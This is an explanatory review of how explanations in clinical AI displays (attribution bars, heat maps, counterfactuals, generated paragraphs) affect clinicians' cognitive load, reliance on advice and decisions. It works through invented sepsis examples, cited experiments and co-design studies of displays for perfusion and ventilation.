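# Explanations in Clinical AI Displays: Transparency, Cognitive Load and Clinicians' Decisions

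## What clinical AI displays show and what cognitive load is

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a doctor or nurse a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. The first ones appeared in the late 1950s and followed explicit rules, according to *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review of 31 studies in which clinicians tried out such systems. Many current ones use a statistical model that has learned patterns from earlier patients' records. Such a model can be accurate even though nobody can easily follow how it gets from a patient's readings to its output. Designers therefore often add an explanation to the display. The display is everything the clinician sees of the system, including scores, alerts, charts, text and controls. An explanation is any information about why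 the system gave a particular output or how far to rely on it.

### One patient, one score

In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman is on an ordinary ward two days after bowel surgery. Her heart rate is 118 beats a minute. Her latest blood test shows 3.4 millimoles per litre of lactate, a substance that can build up when tissues run short of oxygen. A healthy value is usually below about 2. The ward's system estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The screen shows a sepsis risk of 0.38 beside her name. If the model's probabilities are accurate, about 38 of every 100 patients with this score will develop sepsis. Her score is above the hospital's alert threshold of 0.30, so a nurse receives an alert.

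The commonest way to explain the 0.38 is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the prediction:

0.10 (baseline) + 0.14 (lactate) + 0.08 (heart rate) + 0.06 (age) = 0.38

The baseline is the model's average prediction over a reference group of patients, which is what it would output without any information about this patient. An input that lowered the risk would have a minus sign. Most displays draw the shares as bars.

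The usual method for working out the shares is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted from game theory in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The software adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction, which often depends on the order. In a hypothetical case, lactate comes first and raises the prediction from 0.10 to 0.20, and heart rate then raises it to 0.32. In the opposite order, heart rate raises it only to 0.14, and lactate then raises it to 0.32. Lactate contributes 0.10 in one order and 0.18 in the other, so its share is the average, 0.14. Heart rate contributes 0.12 and 0.04, so its share is 0.08. Age, in this example, adds 0.06 wherever it comes. Three inputs make eight combinations to evaluate and thirty make more than a billion, so real systems usually estimate the shares or use the model's structure to calculate them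 faster.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among explanations that add up in this way, only these averages meet three conditions: the shares sum to the model's actual output, an absent input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, that software may draw the same kind of chart in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not. When a probability goes from 0.10 to 0.38, it rises by 0.28, but the log-odds rise by about 1.71. A nurse who read a log-odds bar of 0.85 as 85 percentage points would be badly misled.

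### What the sum leaves open

The arithmetic describes the model, but people easily mistake it for a description of the patient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists misreadings that have appeared in published applied papers, including the claims that an input caused the prediction and that raising the input by one unit would change the prediction by the size of the input's share. No standard attribution method supports either claim without strong extra assumptions.

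The claim about changing an input fails for the ward patient. Her heart rate has a share of 0.08, but if the model had no heart rate for her, its output would fall by 0.12, to 0.26 (0.20 from lactate and the baseline, plus 0.06 for age). The drop is larger than the share because part of lactate's share depended on the fast heart rate and would be lost too. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, work through a similar case with a heart disease model. A 43-year-old patient has a share of −0.22 for age and a 53-year-old has a share of zero, so a doctor might naturally conclude that the younger patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were older. That inference is safe only if each input acts on the prediction separately from the others. The paper describes a model for which the chart of age shares slopes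 upwards while the patient's own prediction falls with age.

An attribution chart also doesn't show whether a feature causes the outcome. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a well-known model, studied by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that rated patients with asthma as less likely to suffer complications. Those patients had received more aggressive care, which the model could not take into account. An attribution chart for this model could accurately show asthma with a minus sign, and a clinician who read that as a medical effect would draw the dangerous conclusion that asthma is protective. In an example in *cc-Shapley* (2026), the same calculation makes a high carbohydrate intake look protective against diabetes.

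The bars also do not show whether the model is right. If the laboratory had mixed up two blood samples and the patient's true lactate were 1.1, the shares would still sum to 0.38. But the nurse can see from the bars that the score depends largely on lactate, and can repeat the test.

### Six ways to show the same prediction

Attribution bars are one choice among several. The table gives the ward patient's score in six forms, all invented.

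| Form | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|
| Score only | Sepsis risk 0.38 |
| Score with confidence | Sepsis risk 0.38: high-risk group. Confidence 0.70 |
| Attribution bars | Baseline 0.10; lactate +0.14; heart rate +0.08; age +0.06 |
| Similar past patients | Of the 50 most similar patients in this hospital's records, 17 developed sepsis |
| What would change the result | With a lactate of 2.1 and everything else the same, the risk would be 0.29 and there would be no alert |
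| Paragraph from a language model | "Sepsis risk is raised, mainly because of a lactate of 3.4 and a heart rate of 118. Her age adds to the concern. Dehydration after surgery could also produce both readings." |

The two numbers in the second row are easy to confuse. The 0.38 concerns the patient. The 0.70 is a confidence score, the system's estimate of how likely its own output is to be right, in this case that she belongs in the high-risk group. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covered 82 user studies, only four of which dealt with the model's certainty. In two of those four, it came up because participants missed having this information. Feature importance, the type of explanation that includes attribution bars, appeared in 58 of the 82.

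Showing similar past patients fits the way clinicians already reason from cases. The 17 in 50 comes to 0.34, which differs from the model's estimate of 0.38 because it is a count from the records. That count depends on what the software treats as "similar". Fifty patients with the same age and lactate might include few who had just come out of surgery. Fourteen of the 82 studies used examples of some kind.

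The "what would change the result" statement, or counterfactual explanation, appeared in eight. It describes a similar, imaginary patient for whom the model gives a different result. Günther and colleagues use the example of a loan applicant to show how much people read into such a statement. She is told that her account balance should be $14,000 instead of $4,000, and she assumes that a larger balance would also work and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she is older. Both assumptions can be wrong if the model is complicated. On a ward, the advice could be out of date in perhaps two hours, because the patient's heart rate will have changed. The statement also isn't a treatment instruction, since lowering the patient's lactate to 2.1 would silence the alert whether or not it did anything about an infection.

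The paragraph is the easiest to read but the hardest to check. Its last sentence is medically reasonable, but it doesn't describe anything the model used, because the model has no input for dehydration. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues distinguish between whether an explanation gives the causes the model really used and whether its content is medically true. Only one of their 82 studies assessed whether the stated causes were the ones the model used. Eleven assessed whether the content was true, which the researchers expect to matter more as generated explanations spread. Gambetti and colleagues describe an early clinical example of generated explanations, GutGPT, which joined a language model to a conventional predictor of gastrointestinal bleeding and turned charts of the predictor's behaviour into prose.

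### Heat maps

A list of shares is of little use for an image, because it would need a number for each of a million pixels. The usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the regions of the image that most influenced the prediction. Suppose the ward patient has a chest X-ray and a second model classifies it as probable pneumonia. The common type of image model, a convolutional neural network, contains many coarse grids, each of which records where in the picture a particular visual pattern occurs. As Gambetti and colleagues explain, class activation mapping multiplies each grid by its weight in the diagnosis and adds the grids together. The software then stretches the result over the X-ray. This works only for networks with a particular final stage. Grad-CAM, the more general version, calculates each weight from how much the diagnosis score would change if the grid changed slightly, so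 developers can apply it to convolutional networks without rebuilding them.

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not what the model detected there. Red over the lower left lung could mean the model detected fluid, an old scar or a fold in the patient's gown. The map is more useful when it highlights something clearly irrelevant, such as a label in the corner of the X-ray, which would be a good reason to distrust the result. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of a pneumonia model that relied on features of the X-ray specific to the hospital rather than on signs of disease.

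### One prediction and the whole model

The explanations described so far each concern a single output. A display can also give facts about the model as a whole, such as whose records the developers trained it on, how often it misses sepsis, and how many of its alerts are false. The ward system's display might read "trained on 60,000 adult admissions at three city hospitals; detects 80 of 100 sepsis cases; 3 in 10 alerts precede sepsis". Padmanabhan and colleagues classify such facts as transparency, and the reasons for an individual prediction as explainability. Regulators are interested in both.

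These facts help a clinician decide how much weight to give the score, which attribution bars cannot do. If the training hospitals treated few patients over 70, the nurse has a reason to doubt the 0.38 that no breakdown of it would show. The facts also stay the same for every patient, so she can learn them once, away from the bedside, while she has to read the bars again for each patient.

### Cognitive load

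Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task such as reading demands, compared with the limited amount a person can hold in mind at once. A classic estimate of that limit is about seven unfamiliar items. The educational psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s to explain why some lessons overwhelm students, and researchers later applied it to software.

The theory separates the effort that the task itself requires (intrinsic load) from the effort that its presentation adds (extraneous load). The ward patient is hard to assess on any screen because her lactate and heart rate fit sepsis but also fit bleeding or dehydration, and the nurse has to weigh them together with the operation and the drug chart. Experience lowers this intrinsic load, because a senior clinician may recognise one familiar pattern where a newcomer sees five separate readings. The display's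 design adds extraneous load if the attribution bars sit in one window and the blood results in another, because the nurse then has to remember numbers while she switches between them. An explanation may save her a search through the record for the reading that matters, or it may give her three more numbers to process about things she already knew.

Researchers measure cognitive load mainly with questionnaires, task times or eye tracking. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their effort, frustration and performance, commonly on scales from 0 to 100. In the original scoring, they then compare these six factors in all fifteen possible pairs and choose which one in each pair mattered more. Their choices are used to weight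 the ratings. *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians* explains that the weighting is now less popular because it takes time, and that many studies report the plain average, or "raw" score, instead.

The choice between raw and weighted scores can change the result. Suppose a nurse gives 70 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 80 for time pressure, 60 for effort, 50 for frustration and 30 for performance (where a high number means she thinks she did badly). Her raw score is 50. If her choices give more weight to mental demand and time pressure, her weighted score can be 65. Another nurse could also have a raw score of 50 with little time pressure but a frustration score of 90 because the screen kept freezing. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for the full version because it gives more insight into where the workload comes from.

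Workload questionnaires may not measure load well. *Cognitive ergonomics and robotic surgery* notes that people usually fill them in after the procedure, although load rises and falls during it. In a controlled experiment, *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) compared the NASA-TLX with another workload questionnaire and found little evidence that the two measured the same thing, or that either detected the differences that matter to interface researchers. The paper also cites a review that counted 68 definitions of mental workload, and an older statement that "nobody seems to know what mental workload is". These problems don't justify discarding the scores, but a difference of a few points between two displays is weak evidence that one imposes less load. Comparing results across studies is even harder because the measures vary. Of the 82 studies that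 Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 20 assessed cognitive load, but only five of those used the NASA-TLX, and nine others used questions written by their own researchers.

Decision time looks more objective, and a computer can record it without interrupting anyone, but it is ambiguous. A nurse who answers the sepsis alert in four seconds may have found the display clear, or may have dismissed the alert without considering it. One who takes forty seconds may be confused, or may be checking the lactate as she should. Time is meaningful only alongside the accuracy of the decision, so studies of intensive care displays record both, as *Association of Data Integration Technologies With Intensive Care Clinician Performance* describes.

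Eye tracking can measure cognitive load during a task. *Cognitive Ergonomics*, a review on outpatient practice, reports that pupils widen and rapid eye movements slow down as load rises. But pupils also respond to light, so a bright explanation panel could shrink them and make load look lower than it is. *Cognition in the cockpit*, a study of pilots, accounts for this by expressing pupil size as the percentage change from a baseline recorded under the same screen lighting, so a pupil that widens from 3.0 to 3.3 millimetres counts as a 10 per cent rise. The laboratory study *Prediction of intrinsic and extraneous cognitive load with oculometric and biometric indicators* seated people 57 centimetres from the tracker and calibrated it before each task, which seems impractical on a ward round. Researchers also interpret narrowing pupils differently. The trial protocol *Investigating Information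 Visualization to Combat Information Overload in Electronic Health Records* treats rapid narrowing as a sign of cognitive fatigue, whereas the outpatient review takes a smaller pupil to mean lower load.

The same protocol also counts clicks and uses the System Usability Scale, a short satisfaction questionnaire. Usability is the extent to which people can do their work with a product effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction. It is broader than cognitive load, since a display may be effortless to read but still useless because the alert arrives after the nurse's shift has ended. Usability also doesn't depend on whether the advice is good.

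### Following advice, right and wrong

Suppose the system shows the score and also recommends blood cultures and antibiotics for the ward patient. The nurse and the doctor on call can follow or reject this advice, which may be right or wrong.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct decision | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Correct decision |

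Overreliance is following the system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Overall accuracy can hide both. Suppose the system's advice is right for 85 of 100 patients. A doctor who always follows it makes 85 correct decisions and repeats all 15 errors. A doctor who catches 10 of the errors but rejects 10 pieces of correct advice also makes 85 correct decisions. An explanation that led the first doctor to decide like the second would reduce overreliance and increase underreliance, but leave overall accuracy the same.

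Filling in the table requires knowing which advice was right, which is often impossible on a real ward. If a patient receives antibiotics early and never develops sepsis, the advice may have prevented it or been a false alarm. Much of the evidence on reliance therefore comes from vignette experiments, in which clinicians decide about written or pictured cases whose answers the researchers already know. Many studies measure only trust, which is how people feel about the system, rather than what they do with its advice. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues counted 31 studies that measured trust and list only two under reliance.

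The nurse on the ward may have a minute for this alert, and she has seven other patients. She can read a bare 0.38 at a glance. Bars, past cases or a paragraph take longer, and she has to read them within the same minute. The added information is worthwhile if it moves enough decisions out of the two error cells to justify the time and the load. Gambetti and colleagues report that explanations generally raise clinicians' trust and confidence and frequently raise their cognitive load too. These findings don't settle whether explanations are worthwhile, because a clinician can feel surer while following bad advice.

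## Theory: when an explanation is worth the time it takes to read

The usual argument for explanations is that they let clinicians catch the system's mistakes, as when a ward nurse repeats a doubtful lactate test. Whether clinicians catch enough mistakes this way to justify the time spent reading depends on a few quantities, and researchers disagree mostly about what determines those quantities.

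### The arithmetic of catching errors

Suppose that a system's advice is wrong in 20 per cent of cases. Clinicians who see explanations catch an extra 10 per cent of those errors, but they also reject 2 per cent of the correct advice because of the explanation. Over 1,000 pieces of advice, they catch 20 more of the 200 errors and reject 16 of the 800 correct pieces, for a net gain of 4 correct decisions. If each explanation takes 15 seconds to read, the reading takes about 4.2 hours in total, or a little over an hour for each extra correct decision.

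Even that small gain depends on clinicians making the right decision after they reject wrong advice. They always will if there are only two options, but they may not if there are several possible diagnoses. If only 16 of the 20 caught errors end in the right decision, the gain is zero. The gain also depends on how often the advice is wrong. If it were wrong in only 10 per cent of cases, the clinicians would catch 10 errors but reject 18 pieces of correct advice, so the explanations would do net harm. With these rates, explanations help only if the advice is wrong more than one time in six.

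Faster reading would help little. Even at 7.5 seconds per explanation, clinicians would spend half an hour reading for each extra correct decision. But if they caught an extra 30 per cent of the errors instead of an extra 10, they would make 44 more correct decisions, with less than six minutes of reading for each. The theory therefore needs to explain what share of the errors clinicians catch.

### Explanations that people can check

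*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the advice with less effort than solving the problem themselves. In the paper's main example, a system reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the user can only trust the system or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall.

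An explanation that shows whether a system's answer is right makes even an inaccurate system useful. In one example, a person labels images correctly 80 per cent of the time and the system only 10 per cent, but the system's explanations always show whether its label is right. The person accepts the correct labels and does the rest alone, so their combined accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a system together do better than either would alone.

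Explanations rarely lead to complementary performance, in which a person advised by an AI makes better decisions than either would alone. Fok and Weld list 29 results from published experiments. In 21 of them, people with explanations did not achieve complementary performance. In three more they did, but so did people who saw only the advice and a confidence score. The remaining five all involved explanations that people could check, such as a highlighted path through a maze. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable when the results were already public, so knowing the results could have influenced their classification.

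Some medical advice is easy to check. If an alert warns against penicillin and shows the allergy entry in the patient's record, a nurse can confirm it in seconds. Nothing on the screen can confirm a sepsis risk of 0.38, because it is a prediction about something that has not happened yet. The nurse can check the inputs, but the prediction may be wrong even if they are correct.

Fok and Weld describe two mistakes people make when they inspect such an explanation. They may accept wrong advice because the explanation is believable. For example, the ward patient's lactate and heart rate really are high, but the cause is bleeding. They may also reject correct advice because the explanation looks wrong. If the bars gave most of the weight to the patient's age, the nurse might dismiss the alert even though the patient had sepsis. Even if she didn't dismiss it, she would have to assess the patient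 from scratch and would save no time.

They also expect explanations to fail when the user has to choose among options but sees the reasoning for only one. In a maze with three exits, the user needs to see the paths to all three to know which exit is nearest. Similarly, a clinician on the ward would need to see the evidence for sepsis, bleeding and dehydration side by side, which is more to read.

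Overreliance is hard to define when nobody can verify the advice. Clinicians are usually said to overrely when they follow advice that turns out to be wrong. Suppose two patients have identical records, both score 0.38, and the nurse acts on both alerts. If only one patient develops sepsis, the nurse overrelied on the other alert by this definition, though she could not have told the two patients apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge her strategy, and define reliance as appropriate when the system can be expected to do better than the person, whatever happens afterwards. Experiments still commonly define overreliance by outcome.

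### The effort of checking

An explanation that lets people check an AI's advice helps only if they use it to do so. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat this as a choice, though not always a conscious one, between accepting the advice, doing the task alone, and using the explanation to check the advice. Accepting takes no effort. If checking takes about as much effort as doing the task, the explanation gives people no new reason to check, and many will accept the advice.

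In a test of this idea, online workers solved mazes with four possible exits, using advice from a simulated system that chose the right exit 80 per cent of the time. Some workers saw only the system's choice. Others also saw its path drawn on the maze, and when the advice was wrong, the path went through a wall. On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, showing the path made no clear difference to overreliance. On mazes of 50 by 50, which are tedious to solve by eye, it reduced overreliance.

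Further experiments varied the effort and the reward. When a list of written directions replaced the drawn path, people accepted wrong advice about as often as they did with no explanation. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance. In an exploratory test, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed the wrong advice, although only 15 people saw that version.

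These results offer a good reason why explanations so often fail in experiments, but solving a maze is not much like clinical work. A wrong path through a maze always contains a visible error, while the attribution chart for a wrong sepsis score may look normal. The prediction about effort applies more readily to hospitals. A nurse with seven other patients can spare fifteen seconds less easily than a paid volunteer at home, so the same explanation will probably get fewer careful readings on a busy ward. However, the higher stakes of a medical decision give clinicians more reason to read carefully.

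### Explanations that persuade

People who don't check an explanation may still find it convincing. A fluent paragraph of medical reasoning can make advice look well founded even when the advice is wrong. When this happens, explanations increase reliance on both correct and incorrect advice.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 exam-style cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each case, students divided 100 points among five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right, saw advice from GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, and then divided the points again. About half the students, chosen at random, also saw a paragraph of reasoning with the advice. GPT-4o was right on 73.4 per cent of the question bank, and the students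 knew its accuracy was above 70 per cent. They averaged 61.7 per cent on a preliminary test without advice.

| Average points on the correct drug | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 87.4 | 93.7 | +6.3 |
| Advice was wrong | 14.3 | 9.4 | −4.9 |

To find out whether students trusted the system too much, Khanna and colleagues compared them with an ideal reasoner who knows how accurate it is. Suppose a student gives drug B a 30 per cent chance, and the system recommends B. The system recommends B 73 per cent of the time when B is correct. If its errors are spread evenly over the four wrong drugs, it recommends B 6.75 per cent of the time when another drug is correct. The student's new estimate should be:

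(0.30 × 0.73) / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.0675) = 0.82

In this model, a persuasive explanation multiplies the weight of the recommendation. If it doubled the 0.30 × 0.73 term, the estimate would rise to 0.90, and the student would be treating the system as though it were about 84 per cent accurate.

The researchers applied this calculation in reverse to the students' actual answers. Students with explanations behaved as though the system were 88.2 per cent accurate when it was right and 79.2 per cent accurate when it was wrong. For students without explanations, the figures were 83.9 and 75.8 per cent. So students trusted the advice too much even without explanations, and explanations raised that trust by a similar amount whether the advice was right or wrong, as the persuasion account predicts.

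Explanations help on balance if the advice is right more than about 44 per cent of the time. If *a* is the share of advice that is right, the average change is 6.3*a* − 4.9(1 − *a*) points, which is zero when *a* = 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 0.44. When 73 per cent of the advice is right, the average gain is 3.3 points.

The abstract of an earlier draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives different effects, +4.3 and −4.6 points. These imply a break-even accuracy of about 52 per cent and an overall gain of about 1.9 points, but the draft reports a gain of 3.2. That gain comes from the regression estimates in the draft's tables, +6.0 and −4.4. The tables also contain the same averages as the current version. The 4.3 and 4.6 look like a mistake, and the current version no longer uses them for accuracy.

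The break-even point is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the regression estimate of the harm runs from 0.3 to 8.6 points. With a benefit of 6.0, that would put the break-even point anywhere from 5 to 59 per cent.

The direction of the effect matters more than the exact figure. Explanations become more valuable in this experiment as the system improves, because students gain by following it, whereas in the invented example they stopped being worthwhile once the system was accurate enough. But a hospital with a very accurate system might get its staff to follow it without giving them anything to read. Students with explanations put an average of between 70 and 72 points on the correct drug, and they would have averaged about 73 if they had always put all 100 points on the system's choice.

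In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly raise it compared with no explanation. If correct explanations had no benefit, showing explanations would lower accuracy on average unless every one was correct, but a trial of this size could easily miss a benefit of a few points.

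An obvious remedy is to show the system's uncertainty. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make explanations more dangerous, but their evidence is thin. They gave some students two options with probabilities, such as 70 and 30 per cent, instead of a single recommendation. When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation reduced the points students put on the correct drug by 6.6 in this format and by 3.1 with a single recommendation. The difference between these reductions is barely larger than its standard error. After wrong advice, students who saw probabilities with an explanation also still put slightly more points on the correct drug (11.6) than students who saw a single recommendation without one (10.4).

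### Explaining only confident advice

Khanna and colleagues propose that systems should explain their advice only when the model's confidence is above a threshold. They estimate that this policy would gain 4.4 points, compared with 3.3 for explaining everything. But the 4.4 appears to be the gain per explained case, and only 52 per cent of cases are above the threshold. Averaged over all cases, the gain is about 2.3 points, less than the gain from explaining everything.

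The policy does poorly because the model's confidence barely distinguishes right advice from wrong. Advice above the threshold was right 74.4 per cent of the time, which implies about 72 per cent below it. Both figures are far above the 44 per cent break-even, so withholding explanations loses a benefit. In the earlier draft, 45 per cent of cases were above the threshold, and advice in those cases was right 91 per cent of the time. Even then, the remaining advice would be right about 59 per cent of the time, still above break-even. If explanations have similar effects on both sides of the threshold, withholding them raises accuracy only where the advice is wrong more often than right, and such advice probably shouldn't be shown.

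Saving time is a better reason to use a threshold. On these figures, explaining only the half of the advice with the highest confidence keeps about 70 per cent of the gain with 52 per cent of the reading.

Their other proposal, to explain advice only to less competent clinicians, has the same problem, since the estimated gain of 4.7 points applies to only half the students. Explanations may still harm some of the more competent half. Among students who were competent but unsure, explanations cut the points on the correct drug from 22.4 to 10.0 when the advice was wrong and added only 3.6 points when it was right. The net effect for this group was a slight loss of 0.7 points.

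### Making people think first

If people accept explained advice too readily, a designer can try to make them think first, an approach called cognitive forcing. The display might hide the sepsis score until the nurse has recorded her own assessment, or make her wait before the explanation appears. The idea comes from psychology, which distinguishes fast, intuitive judgement from slow, deliberate judgement. A forcing step interrupts the fast kind. It also changes the balance of effort, because accepting the advice now takes some work.

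In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise, forcing steps reduced overreliance. But people also followed less of the right advice, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose its display based on staff preference could easily end up with one that staff perform worse with.

Forcing also takes time. Suppose, in the invented example, that a forcing step adds 20 seconds to each case and doubles both the extra errors caught and the right advice rejected. The gain rises from 4 correct decisions to 8, but the time rises from 4.2 hours to 9.7, so each extra correct decision takes about 73 minutes instead of 62. Forcing is worth the added time only if it helps people reject wrong advice in particular, not just advice in general.

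*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six designs in an experiment on meal planning for diabetes. Showing the system's confidence raised accuracy. Asking people reflective questions or asking for their own input did not raise it significantly, but with only 18 people per design, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Everyone answered each question alone before seeing any advice, but when the advice was wrong, people still abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had originally got right. Seeing the advice first may be worse, since Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that this order led to poorer outcomes when the AI was wrong.

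### When there is no time to check

In an emergency, a doctor may have no time for checking or for a forcing step. In *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?*, Wabro argues on ethical grounds against explanations in such cases. He developed the argument with two colleagues after interviewing software engineers in computational cardiology. Explanation methods make their own errors, which often take close analysis to find. A doctor who must act immediately can't do that analysis, so the explanation could mislead the doctor and injure the patient. Wabro concludes that a well-designed system without explanations may be ethically preferable to a less well-designed one with them.

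The conclusion is easy to accept because it compares a good system with a worse one. It is harder to say whether a hurried doctor is better off with or without an explanation from the same system. The persuasion account gives Wabro some support on this question, because an explanation can convince someone who has only glanced at it. Khanna and colleagues expect clinicians under time pressure to be more susceptible than their students were, but they did not test this, which would require experiments with time limits.

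The best reply to Wabro is that removing the explanation leaves the wrong advice in place. A doctor with no time to examine an explanation may have no time to examine the advice either, and will then depend on the system's accuracy with or without an explanation. In the draft by Khanna and colleagues, students who started with the correct answer put about 80 points on it before they saw wrong advice. Afterwards they put 36 points on it if the advice came alone and 21 if it came with an explanation. The explanation made the drop larger, as Wabro would expect, but most of the drop occurred with the advice alone.

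Not every explanation needs close analysis. A line such as "lactate 3.4, taken at 06:10" takes about two seconds to read, and it could reveal that the score depends on an old result. Longer explanations can wait until the team reviews the emergency afterwards. They may still be useful then, as *Critical Engagement* defends transparency on the ground that it can help practitioners improve their practice. Wabro's argument is strong against a chart or a paragraph that a doctor has to interpret in seconds, but much weaker against a single checkable fact beside the score.

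## Design studies: how clinicians help shape explanation displays

A hospital that wants to show a single checkable fact beside the score still has to decide which fact to show and whether to put the rest of the explanation behind a button or leave it out. These choices depend on who reads the screen and what else they are doing, so many design teams ask the clinicians. In co-design, a team develops a display with its future users, from the first list of needs to a tested prototype.

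### From watching the work to testing a prototype

Co-design often starts with observation. A designer who follows a ward nurse for a shift might notice that she reads alerts on a shared computer in the corridor, or that the doctor who prescribes antibiotics never opens the screen with the score. Staff may not think to mention such things in an interview because they are ordinary. The team uses these observations to decide where the display goes, who sees it and how many seconds they have to read it.

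Workshops bring several users together to set priorities. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2025), in *User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 11 projects. In one, a Danish team trying to predict dangerous heart rhythms combined fieldwork with design workshops, though with only two cardiologists. In another, an American team trying to predict complications after surgery had 21 physicians and anaesthetic nurses sort cards. Each card typically names one piece of information, and designers use the piles as a first layout.

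In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed and tested a prototype with eight perfusionists, the specialists who run the heart-lung machine during cardiac surgery. They first interviewed six of the perfusionists about their duties, the aids they already use and what goes wrong. Two researchers condensed the recordings into user stories, which describe each task, the decision it involves and the information it requires. They also used affinity mapping, grouping similar remarks and then combining similar groups to identify a few recurring problems. The perfusionists saw fatigue as the main cause of surgical errors and attributed it to hours of scanning monitors and answering alarms. The researchers concluded that the display should highlight important information and otherwise demand little attention.

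Four perfusionists then commented on wireframes, which are plain outline drawings of a screen. The researchers had deliberately left the boxes for patient information empty, and the perfusionists filled them with other illnesses, past operations, medications, allergies and laboratory results. They also compared three ways to explain a recommendation (a decision tree, a table of probabilities and a counterfactual) and preferred the tree. The wireframe had one button to reject the advice and another to request a different action, and people were confused about what each did, a problem that is easy to fix in a drawing.

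For the clickable prototype, the team renamed the second button "alternative action", kept only the decision tree and coloured the branch that led to the advice. It put a live list of operating-theatre events next to the vital-signs monitor, where perfusionists already look. Five perfusionists then did 15 tasks, such as finding a scan or asking for an explanation, while thinking aloud, a method that shows where people get lost and what they expected to find. They completed 63 of 75 attempts (84 per cent) without help. They had most trouble filtering the list of events and switching between the live and review modes, so those controls are obvious candidates for the next revision.

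Clinicians on the research team wrote the advice and the reasons for it themselves, without an AI model. A team that works this way can find faults in the layout before anyone has spent a year on a model. But the 84 per cent only measures whether people could operate the screen, not whether they would catch bad advice.

### A display for mechanical ventilation

*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work in intensive care. The European project IntelliLung is developing a system that recommends settings for ventilators, the machines that push air into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe adequately. The settings include the volume of each breath and the number of breaths a minute. The team had already established that the display would run on a tablet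 beside the ventilation monitor. Its main users would be resident physicians and nurses authorized to change the settings.

The researchers showed clinicians simple drawings of 17 kinds of explanation in a questionnaire and used their preferences to narrow these to five. The main screen shows two of them next to the recommendation. One is a confidence score (a traffic light with a percentage and a label), and the other is an outlier warning, which names any input with a highly unusual value. A button opens a more detailed second screen that lists the inputs available to the system, shows the importance of each as a bar, and gives a simple rule that approximates how the system reached its recommendation.

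Four physicians and four nurses at a German university hospital reviewed the mock-up in separate sessions, partly so that the physicians would not influence the nurses. Each group looked at a screen in silence, discussed it, and together answered questions such as which input had an importance of 80 per cent. They then chose among several versions of each explanation on the second screen, and each person rated the chosen version.

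| Part of the display | Physicians | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value behind an outlier warning | Not important | Important |
| Space for the warning when there is none | Should read "No Input Warning" | Should be empty |
| List of available inputs | Chose the fullest version, with values and times | Chose the briefest version, with ticks and crosses |
| Importance of each input | Chose seven bars; suitable for clinical work | Chose seven bars; mostly unsuitable for clinical work |
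| Approximate rule | Wanted it removed | Did not see it |

The nurses also asked for a way to mark a warning as seen and to correct a wrong value by hand. With manual correction, a nurse on the sepsis ward could have fixed the mixed-up lactate result immediately.

Both groups answered the questions about the screens correctly. The nurses mostly agreed that the importance bars were easy to understand, but they didn't expect to use them. One physician also wrote of the bars, "Which consequences should be drawn?", a question that training people to read the chart would not answer.

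These nurses and physicians differed in more than their jobs, so the comparison is not clear evidence that nurses want less detail than physicians, though some earlier research also suggests they do. All four physicians had taken part in earlier stages of the project and had done research on ventilation. The nurses had at least nine years' experience in intensive care but had never seen the system, and they got a longer introduction and a slightly altered mock-up. People who have been involved in a project for some time will probably read its charts more patiently than people seeing them for the first time.

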